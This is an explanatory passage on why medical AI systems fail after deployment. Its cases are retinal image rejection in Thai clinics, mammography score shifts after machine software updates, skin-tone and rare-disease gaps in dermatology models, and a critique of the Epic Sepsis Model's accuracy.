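In Thailand, the difficulty was often getting a usable image. The country has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph the back of patients' eyes to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Google supplied a system to grade these photographs on the spot. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it.

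In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken. Pupils stay small in bright light, which makes it harder to take a clear picture of the retina. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* also describes differences in lighting between the clinics. Nurses had many patients to photograph in a short time, so they couldn't keep retaking a picture until the system accepted it. Slow internet connections also delayed results, because each image had to reach a server first.

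Before the clinics had the system, a nurse looked at each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they assessed the images, so an automatic grader could help these clinics. But a patient whose photograph the system rejected might have to travel to a specialist on another day, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture.

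A test that includes only readable images can't show how often a system rejects images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a deep-learning system on 25,326 gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme. The images came from the right country and the right kind of patient, but the test set excluded the unreadable images that were common in the clinics.

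The effect depends on what happens to patients whose photographs are rejected. Suppose a system has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% on readable photographs, and a fifth of patients have unreadable ones. If those patients go home without further examination, the system finds only 0.8 × 95% = 76% of all cases. If staff refer all of them to a specialist, 76% + 20% = 96% of patients with the disease are referred, but so are 24% of healthy patients, instead of 5%. Both calculations assume that the disease is equally common in patients with readable and unreadable photographs. It may well be more common in those with unreadable ones, since diabetes makes cataracts more likely and cataracts blur the picture.

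Image quality also varies between settings in richer countries. According to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*, researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia found that photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. Automatic grading would be most useful in primary care, because no specialist is there to look at the image. A developer who collects test images in eye clinics will therefore underestimate the rejection rate in primary care.

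A larger study in the Thai programme had much more favourable results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened at clinics between December 2018 and March 2020, with the system giving its results during the visit. The system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened vision and found 91.4% of such cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked its work. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), and an ungradable image was one of the accepted reasons. Referring patients with ungradable images is sensible, but a programme with few specialists has to plan for the extra referrals. The specialists' checks were part of the service under study, so the results don't show how safe the system would be without them.

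### A software update to mammography machines

In breast screening, a change to an imaging machine's software can lead to the wrong decision even when the image is readable. Screening programmes X-ray healthy women every two or three years and recall those with suspicious images for further tests. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. Most AI systems for breast screening give each mammogram a score, and the programme recalls women whose scores are above a threshold it has chosen.

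Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial system, on the mammograms of 55,916 women from the Scottish region of Grampian, taken between 2016 and 2019. Its makers had trained and tested it on images from four manufacturers' machines, including the manufacturer that Grampian used, but not on images from that model of machine. At the threshold its makers had set beforehand, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service had recalled. Mia still ranked women with cancer above women without it very well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the AUC alone would not have revealed the high recall rate.

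Mia's makers calculated a new threshold from part of the Grampian data. The researchers then noticed that the recall rate had jumped on each of four machines. The dates differed, but each matched an update of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia had not changed, yet its monthly recall rate rose from 8–13% before the update to 24–39% after it, while the human readers' rates hardly changed. The staggered dates make the update a convincing explanation, because a change in the women attending or in the season would have affected all the machines at once.

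The principle of the repair is simple. If s is a woman's score and t is the threshold, then

recall rate = P(s ≥ t)

If an update raises every woman's score but leaves the women in the same order, the AUC stays the same and only the threshold t needs to change. A programme can restore the old recall rate by setting t so that the same share of women score above it as before. It can do this without knowing who has cancer, but it needs confirmed cases to measure sensitivity at the new threshold.

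Mia's makers used 16,204 Grampian screens to set separate thresholds for the two software versions. The original threshold was 0.11, and the new ones were 0.27 before the update and 0.43 after it. They had so few cancer cases from after the update that they had to ask for 35 more. The researchers then tested these thresholds on 45,444 other screens.

| | Original threshold | Threshold for each software version | First human reader |
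|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

The new thresholds solved most of the problem, but Mia's recall rate of 13.0% is still well above the human reader's, and Britain expects programmes to recall fewer than 9% of women after both readings. Mia's makers recommend using it with a human reader. The sensitivities count only cancers that the screening service had found, but Mia would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women in the test data whose cancer appeared between screening rounds.

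Google met a similar problem when it tested its own mammography system at 12 screening sites in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the system on 9,266 women's mammograms in the winter of 2023–24, without letting its output affect anyone's care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). They had set its thresholds on data from around 2016. In about the first two weeks, the system's recall rates at the two services running the sites were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers reset the thresholds, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Their target was at most two percentage points above the human reader's rate, which was now 4.7% at both services, so only the first service met it.

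The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and new data, which again suggests a problem with the threshold and not the ranking. Newer machines probably contributed. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, but 6.3% on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the mix of patients and to human readers having become more reluctant to recall women. The study can't separate these causes.

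### When a new threshold is not enough

A threshold set for one machine can be badly wrong for another, even when both are in use at the same time. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish images from GE and Philips machines. Using thresholds set on GE images for Philips images increased false positives by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. Using thresholds set on Philips images for GE images was more dangerous, because it reduced the number of cancers found by 13% to 33%.

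False positives also depend on which women are in the calibration data. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using only women aged 40 to 49 and applied them to the full age range, false positives rose by 130% to 232%. When they combined healthy women from early years with cancer patients from later years, false positives roughly doubled, mainly because the mix of machines and software versions had changed over the years. This mistake is easy to make when cancers are scarce and a team takes them from wherever it can.

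In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) report a case where a threshold from suitable data did not remove most of the error, though it would have in all the earlier examples. They ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of machine. The system gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. They first chose the best single threshold for all three types, which was 23, and then the best threshold for each type.

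| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Women flagged at threshold 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at threshold 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Sensitivity of radiologists | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

With separate thresholds, the system flagged 12.7% of all women instead of 18.6% and found slightly more cancers. But on the Philips machine it flagged only 27 of 35 cancers, while the radiologists had found 33. Lowering the threshold further would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms, because the system was worse at distinguishing Philips images with cancer from those without.

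Blum and colleagues suspect that the system was trained on too few Philips images. An executive of the company told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has published no details. All three systems in the Swedish study did better on Philips images than on GE images, so Philips images aren't inherently difficult. The Swiss comparison included few cancers, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same data, which makes the separate thresholds look somewhat better than they are. Even so, it is sensible to consider not using the system on the Philips machine until the company has improved it, as Blum and colleagues suggest.

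Ranking can also deteriorate in a model that bases its predictions on the right part of the image. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, took three models trained at Duke University and tested them on images from Emory University and a commercial supplier. The AUC for telling malignant from benign masses fell by 0.12 on average. One model was designed to base its predictions on the mass itself and still did so on the outside images, so its decline is unlikely to come from a shortcut in the surrounding tissue. Most of the Duke test images came from GE machines and all of the Emory images came from Hologic machines, but with only 58 Emory patients, the study can't show that the difference in machines caused the decline.

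### The MASAI trial

Screening AI has nevertheless worked well in a large randomised trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the system scored each mammogram in the AI group and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

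The main question was whether this would lead to more interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group over two years. The AI group's rate was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse than the control group's by more than a margin fixed in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group also found 29% more cancers at screening, with 44% less reading work.

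ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction due to AI. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls it non-significant. The higher sensitivity is firmer evidence of a benefit, and the trial is strong evidence that halving the number of readers for most women did no serious harm.

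Randomisation makes this evidence better than any of the retrospective comparisons above. Both groups attended in the same months and at the same sites, so a change in the population or the equipment would have affected both. But the trial tested one AI product in one country, with one type of mammography machine. The product was Transpara, version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The result shows that AI-supported reading can be safe and useful in a screening service, but not that Transpara's scores would mean the same on other machines, or that another product would do as well on the machines in the trial.

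In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so a sudden rise in scores like the one in Grampian would mainly have sent more images to a second reader. A fall in scores, like the one on the Swiss Philips machine, would be more worrying because more women with cancer would have only one reader, who would also see a reassuringly low score. A new site that wants to rely on MASAI should therefore first check how its own machines' scores are distributed.

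*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* also reports encouraging results, from more varied sites. In Germany's screening programme, radiologists found about 18% more cancers with AI support. The study was not randomised, and the radiologists chose when to use the system, so their choices could explain some of the difference.

### Monitoring with and without diagnoses

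After a system goes into service, staff can monitor some data within hours and other data only after years. The data available within hours don't depend on knowing who is ill. They include the make, model and software version recorded with each image, the share of images the system rejects, the distribution of its scores, the share of patients it flags and how often it disagrees with human readers. In the Swiss programme, comparing median scores would have singled out the Philips machine without any diagnoses.

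Large shifts in the recall rate show up quickly. If a system normally recalls 11% of women and an update raises this to 30%, it would recall about 30 of the first 100 women after the update instead of 11. Chance normally moves that count by only about three, and Grampian screened 100 women in less than two working days. Smaller shifts are harder to see. Kelly and colleagues found that recall rates varied widely from week to week, and they waited about two weeks before resetting their thresholds.

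The recall rate is only a proxy for accuracy. It can rise for good reasons, such as when a programme invites more women for their first screening. In the British data from around 2016, human first readers recalled 11.8% of women at their first screening but only 5.5% of women overall, partly because first-time patients had no earlier images for comparison. The rate can also stay constant while the system flags the wrong women. After a programme resets a threshold to restore the usual recall rate, the rate will look normal even if the system now ranks patients less accurately.

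A programme needs confirmed cancers to measure sensitivity, and these are rare. It needs about 85 to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% with reasonable reliability. Grampian's screening found 450 cancers in three years, so collecting 85 at that rate would take nearly seven months. Checking sensitivity in each group of patients takes longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a programme needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. Their London sites found 73 in total during about two months.

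The missed cancers take the longest to appear. A woman recalled after screening usually has a biopsy soon afterwards, but a woman with a clear result may not learn of a cancer until her next screening. Schurz and colleagues calculated that Swedish radiologists had a sensitivity of 93% for cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, 73% for those diagnosed within two years, 54% within three and 33% within four. The radiologists' decisions were the same each time, but longer follow-up adds cancers that they missed, as well as some that were too small to see or didn't yet exist.

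Short follow-up also makes an AI system look worse relative to radiologists than it is. Most cancers found in the first year are found because a radiologist recalled the woman. If the AI's results aren't used in care and it flags a cancer that the radiologists miss, nobody does a biopsy, and the flag counts as a false alarm until the cancer is found later. Schurz and colleagues concluded that a fair comparison needs at least three years of follow-up. Kelly and colleagues used 39 months for their older data, to include the next British screening round, and measured a sensitivity of 54% for the AI and 44% for the first reader. When they counted only cancers found at the original screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91%.

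Four of Grampian's five mammography machines received the new software within the three years that the Aberdeen data cover, so a full count of missed cancers would have applied to a combination of machine and AI that was no longer in use. But a hospital usually knows the date of an update in advance. It can hold back the AI's results for the first few hundred patients, compare their scores with those from before the update, and reset the threshold before the updated system affects anyone's care.

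## Skin-disease models and patients missing from the data

In dermatology, patients and diseases that hardly appear in the data have been a bigger problem for models than new equipment. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026), an audit of 1.1 million skin images, found that only 5.8% show people with skin types V and VI, the two darkest on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale.

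### Testing on light and dark skin

For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built a test set to measure how much this matters. They searched ten years of records at Stanford's clinics for skin biopsies of Black, Hispanic and Latino patients. Clinic staff photograph every lesion they biopsy, usually with a smartphone. For each lesion on dark skin (type V or VI), the researchers looked for one with the same diagnosis on light skin (type I or II). The two patients had to be of the same sex and a similar age. Their diagnoses also had to come from the same three-year period, because phone cameras keep improving. The set, called Diverse Dermatology Images, has 656 photographs: 208 of light skin, 207 of dark skin and 241 of types III and IV, which the researchers did not match.

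A biopsy is much more reliable than a dermatologist's opinion of a photograph, which many other collections use for their labels. Using biopsied lesions also makes the set harder to diagnose than the cases seen in ordinary practice, because doctors seldom biopsy a harmless lesion unless it looks doubtful.

The researchers tested three models that classify lesions as benign or malignant. ModelDerm is available online. DeepDerm follows the design of a well-known network from 2017. HAM 10000 has the same design as DeepDerm but was trained only on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that removes reflections from the skin. Three dermatologists also judged each photograph, and the sensitivity given for them below is based on their majority vote.

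| | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM 10000 | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on original test data | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 | – |
| AUC, all 656 images | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| AUC, light skin | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| AUC, dark skin | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity, light skin | 41% | 69% | 2% | 84% |
| Sensitivity, dark skin | 12% | 23% | 6% | 40% |
| AUC, light skin, common diseases | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
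| AUC, dark skin, common diseases | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

On dark skin, DeepDerm had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. It flagged 23% of cancers and 32% of harmless lesions, compared with 69% and 62% on light skin. Part of the fall in sensitivity therefore comes from the model flagging fewer lesions of both kinds. A lower threshold would catch more cancers, but it would not help the model distinguish them from harmless lesions. HAM 10000 was better than the other two models at ranking cancers above harmless lesions, but it still found almost no cancers because the threshold from its original images was far too high for these images.

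The drop on dark skin is partly due to differences in disease between the two groups. When Daneshjou and colleagues could not find an exact match for a lesion, they accepted a similar diagnosis. As a result, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were of common types, but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin were. When they left out the uncommon diseases, the difference in AUC disappeared for ModelDerm and for the dermatologists. It remained for DeepDerm and HAM 10000, whose training images came mostly from white patients, while ModelDerm's came from white and Asian patients. DeepDerm found about 30 of the 42 common cancers on light skin and 5 of the 16 on dark skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that some of DeepDerm's training images came from the same clinics, so an unfamiliar clinic is unlikely to be the reason. Skin tone probably does matter for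 DeepDerm, but 16 cancers are too few to say how much.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, closed the gap between light and dark skin. The researchers used 60% of the photographs to fine-tune DeepDerm and HAM 10000, 20% to choose between versions and 20% to test them, and repeated this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's to 0.74 and 0.77. Both models improved on light skin too, so some of this gain must come from learning what the clinics' photographs and rarer diseases look like, but DeepDerm gained about twice as much on dark skin. The test images came from the same clinics as the new training images, so the result may not hold at another hospital. AUCs of about 0.75 are also still well below the models' scores on their original data.

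Three training methods designed to even out performance between groups did not help DeepDerm, whose AUC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. Daneshjou and colleagues take this as a sign that the data are the limitation. The result is weak evidence against the methods themselves, which require a group label for each training image. Nobody had recorded skin tone, so the researchers had to use each image's source as the label instead.

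### Diagnoses absent from training

The effect of missing diseases is clearer in a 2019 competition run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Combalia, Codella and colleagues analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022). Sixty-four teams trained algorithms on 25,331 dermatoscope images from Vienna and Barcelona, covering eight diagnoses. The 8,238 test images also included conditions outside those eight, such as scars, eczema and psoriasis, which the algorithms were supposed to put in a ninth category, "not trained".

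The organisers scored the entries by balanced accuracy, which is the share of images an algorithm classifies correctly for each diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The best algorithm scored 82.0% on the Vienna images, which an earlier competition had used, and 58.8% on the Barcelona images, which the organisers had chosen to be closer to clinical practice.

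Diagnoses missing from the training data explain only part of this fall. The median score of all the entries was 68% on the Vienna images, 49% on the Barcelona images of the eight diagnoses in the training data, and 42% when the ninth category was included. So about 19 of the 26 points were lost on those eight diagnoses. Barcelona had also supplied training images, so image quality and the mix of cases are more likely causes than an unfamiliar hospital.

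The seven points lost to the ninth category are an underestimate of the danger. The 25 best algorithms classified 47% of its images as some kind of cancer, most often basal cell carcinoma, which is pink like many scars and inflamed patches. If doctors had followed that advice, almost half of these patients might have had an unnecessary biopsy. The teams knew that such images would appear, and the winners had trained on extra pictures of warts, cysts and healthy skin, but their algorithm recognised only 1.6% of the ninth-category images as outside the eight diagnoses. Dermatologists were right for 26% of these images, and the algorithms for 6% on average. The training data were incomplete, and more images of the eight diagnoses would not have fixed this.

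### Newer models

Average accuracy has improved since then. HealthDay's *Performance of AI human readers compared for skin lesion diagnosis* reports that in one comparison, an early neural network diagnosed 56.7% of lesions correctly, a foundation model 72.2%, and doctors with more than ten years' experience 74.2%. A foundation model learns from a very large and varied collection of images, and developers then adapt it to a particular task.

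These averages do not show how the models did on each skin type. Researchers who have compared skin types have mostly found that the gap persists. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a good overall AUC of about 0.88, but accuracy tended to be higher for skin types I to III than for IV to VI. Accuracy was also substantially lower in community clinics and on smartphones.

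General-purpose chatbots that accept photographs have the same weakness. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy results. Its sensitivity and specificity for melanoma were both lower on skin types III to VI than on types I and II, so a change of threshold could not explain the difference. OpenAI released ChatGPT-4o in May 2024, and the chatbots people use now may perform differently. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025), a dermatologist rated the answers of SkinGPT-4, a model built for skin disease. Its diagnostic accuracy differed by 0.10 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between the lightest and darkest skin.

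Suitable test images are still scarce. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested phone apps on 102 photographs from the Stanford collection. It left out one popular app because the app requires the patient's age and symptoms, which the collection does not include. The definition of the skin-tone groups is also uncertain. According to *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, the Fitzpatrick scale was never meant as a general measure of skin tone, and comparative studies have questioned how valid and repeatable it is.

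### Failing groups that nobody labelled

A small group of patients hardly affects a model's overall sensitivity. Suppose a model finds 90% of cancers in most patients but only 50% in a group that supplies 2% of the cases. Its overall sensitivity is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 50% = 89.2%. Differences between groups can be even harder to see in an AUC because, as *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out, it doesn't show whether the errors at a clinic's chosen threshold fall evenly across groups.

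Reporting results by sex, age or skin type reveals such a group only if it matches one of those labels. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for groups that no label described. One example was a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in the NIH chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used. Its overall AUC was 0.87, but 80% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, who are in danger because they are untreated.

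The missing label can also describe a feature of the disease itself. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which doctors are also more likely to miss. In the ISIC competition, the best algorithms recognised 71% of melanomas with brown pigment and 46% of those without it.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. First, experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label them in the test data, which is reliable for the subtypes they think of. Second, a doctor can look through the model's mistakes for something they share, which is how the researchers noticed the chest drains. This takes less labelling but can easily miss a rare subtype. Third, a program can sort the images into clusters that the network represents similarly, and a doctor can inspect the clusters with the most errors. This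 worked well for pneumothorax, where 84% of images in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. But for a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the known subtypes.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. Training teaches a network to ignore differences that do not affect the diagnosis, such as small variations in how a machine recorded the image. The network can therefore fail to separate images with a troublesome variation from the others, even though it makes more mistakes on them. Hospital records may not help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the attributes easiest to obtain often do not match the groups in which models fail.

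### How few patients a group can leave

Even a perfectly labelled group may be too small for a reliable test. If 2% of patients have some trait, a representative test set of 1,000 patients contains about 20 of them. Suppose all 20 have the disease and the model detects 18. The observed sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the model might miss anywhere from one case in a hundred to nearly one in three.

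In practice the uncertainty is usually greater, because only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity. If a tenth of the patients have it, the 20 patients include about two cases. A model that finds both has an observed sensitivity of 100%, with a confidence interval from 16% to 100%. At these rates, a test set that mirrored the population would need 75,000 to 100,000 patients to include the 150 to 200 cases per group that Kelly and colleagues considered necessary in breast screening.

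*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews PROVE-AI, a recent prospective study in which an algorithm assessed 603 lesions from 435 patients and found 96.8% of the 95 melanomas. The algorithm's developers had set its threshold beforehand to find 95%, so it performed as intended. But 96% of the participants were white, and only about 17 were not. If melanoma was equally common among those 17, they had about four of the 95 melanomas, far too few to support a claim about the algorithm's sensitivity in darker-skinned patients.

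The remedy is to include more of the small group than its share of the population, then weight the results to match the population. Suppose a model finds 90% of cases in most patients but 70% in a group with 2% of the cases, and a tester can test 1,000 cases. A proportional sample would include about 20 cases from that group.

| | Test set mirrors the population | Small group oversampled |
|---|---|---|
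| Cases from the small group | 20 | 200 |
| Cases found in that group | 14 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 46% to 88% | about 63% to 76% |
| Standard error of the overall sensitivity | 0.97 points | 1.04 points |

With 20 cases, the interval almost reaches 90%, so a tester could easily attribute the model's lower accuracy on the group to chance. With 200, the model is clearly less accurate on the group. The overall estimate, 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 70% = 89.6%, remains almost as precise because 800 cases still come from everyone else.

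*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) used this design for rare diseases. The researchers chose 2,500 cases from a Stanford service through which doctors consult dermatologists remotely. To make room for rarer conditions, they kept only 20% of the eczema cases and half of those in two other common categories. They corrected most of their results for this reduction, in effect counting each remaining eczema case five times.

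Oversampling requires knowing who belongs to the group, so it can't help a hidden subset until an auditor has found it. The added patients must also resemble the group's members in ordinary practice, which is doubtful if most of the added patients come from a specialist hospital that sees advanced cancers.

Some researchers propose filling the gap with artificial images. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) notes that the confidence interval for a small group is often wider than the bias an audit is meant to detect, and suggests generating enough test images to narrow it. More images reduce sampling error but cannot correct errors in the generator, which was probably trained on few real examples of the same group. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that image generators can produce unreliable pictures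 of skin disease. Artificial images seem more useful for training, where researchers can check whether they helped by testing the model on a separate set of real patients.

### The dispute over demographic balance

Researchers broadly agree that each group needs enough test cases. They disagree about whether balancing the groups in the training data makes a model fair. The Stanford fine-tuning results support the view that it does, and so does *FairGen* (2026), which added artificial images to training sets of skin photographs, brain scans and chest X-rays. In *FairGen*, the differences in AUC between groups narrowed, mainly because AUC rose for the weaker group rather than falling for the stronger one.

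However, a group's size is a poor guide to how well a model works for its members. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compared models that write reports on chest X-rays. In one American dataset, results were almost always best for Black patients, although they were less than half as numerous as white patients. In a Spanish dataset, people over 65 were by far the largest age group but never had the best results. In both cases, adding images until the groups were equal in size would target the wrong patients.

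The mix of diseases may matter more than demographics. In the remote-consultation cases, *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* found no association between demographic factors and the errors of either the model or the dermatologists, but several categories of skin condition were associated with the model's errors. This fits the Stanford photographs, where rare cancers explained part of the apparent effect of skin tone. These findings do not rule out harm related to skin tone. Groups can differ in which diseases they have, and a model that is bad at diagnosing one group's diseases will serve that group badly.

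Adding images also does little good if their labels are wrong. From photographs alone, the Stanford dermatologists recognised 93% of common cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin. A developer who collected thousands more photographs of dark skin and used dermatologists' opinions as labels could train the model to miss the same cancers. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) studied mammograms with wrong labels in one group, and found that the harm depends on the group's size and how easily a model can tell the groups apart. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) also uses this separability to predict when the proportions of groups in the training data will affect performance. If such predictions are reliable, developers could check whether balancing is likely to help before paying for more data.

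A model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. They used ordinary training, rebalancing and several methods that discourage a model from relying on age, sex or race. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the model missed. For an enlarged heart, models with ordinary training had a gap of 20 percentage points between adults under 40 and those over 80. Some of the corrective methods closed this gap with little loss of AUC.

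The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute they examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. In others it was very strong, with a correlation of 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. Yang and colleagues also tested skin images, but only within one dataset, so their evidence about transfer comes entirely from chest X-rays.

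Developers still have reason to correct models, but fairness has to be measured again at each new site. Models whose internal features revealed less about patients' demographics were often the fairest at other hospitals, so a developer without data from the next site could choose between models on that basis. However, for X-rays with no abnormality, models that were fairer by this measure had larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched reality. A hospital that wants to check a model on its own patients will again face the problem of small groups. The Boston test had more than 8,000 images of Black patients, and few hospitals have that many for every group they serve. Several hospitals may therefore have to pool their cases and report each site's results separately where the numbers allow.

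## A sepsis warning system used in hundreds of hospitals

A chest drain in an X-ray shows that a doctor has already found the collapsed lung. Hospital records contain many more such traces, because staff create them while diagnosing and treating patients. The Epic Sepsis Model uses these records to warn of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, so a warning before doctors notice the illness could save lives.

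Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It is a logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than a neural network:

log-odds of sepsis = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is an item from the patient's record, such as age, heart rate, a laboratory result or a prescription, and each b is a weight that Epic estimated from past patients. The software converts the result into a score from 0 to 100, recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold, which Epic recommends setting between 5 and 8. Antibiotic orders are among the inputs, so if their weight is positive, the score rises once a doctor prescribes antibiotics.

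Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes two problems with the labels. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

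### The test in Michigan

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They counted a hospitalisation as involving sepsis if it met a federal surveillance definition, or if it had diagnostic codes for sepsis along with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. By this standard, 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis.

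The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and found 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%), but missed the other 1,709 (67%). Flagging 18% of patients at random would have found 18% of the cases. About 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients for each true case.

Many of those 843 patients were already receiving treatment. The model found only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in good time, one for every 38 it flagged.

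Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital does before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This last point has some force, because an alert could have mattered a great deal for those patients. The objection to the threshold and tuning doesn't refute the main finding, because an AUC covers every possible threshold, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases than the 67% already missed.

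Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it begins, and he did not accuse Epic of calculation errors.

### Labels and patients

The definition of sepsis can greatly change the result. One later study of the same model identified sepsis from the diagnostic codes hospitals use for billing and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. But that study came from a different hospital, so the higher AUC can't be attributed to the definition alone.

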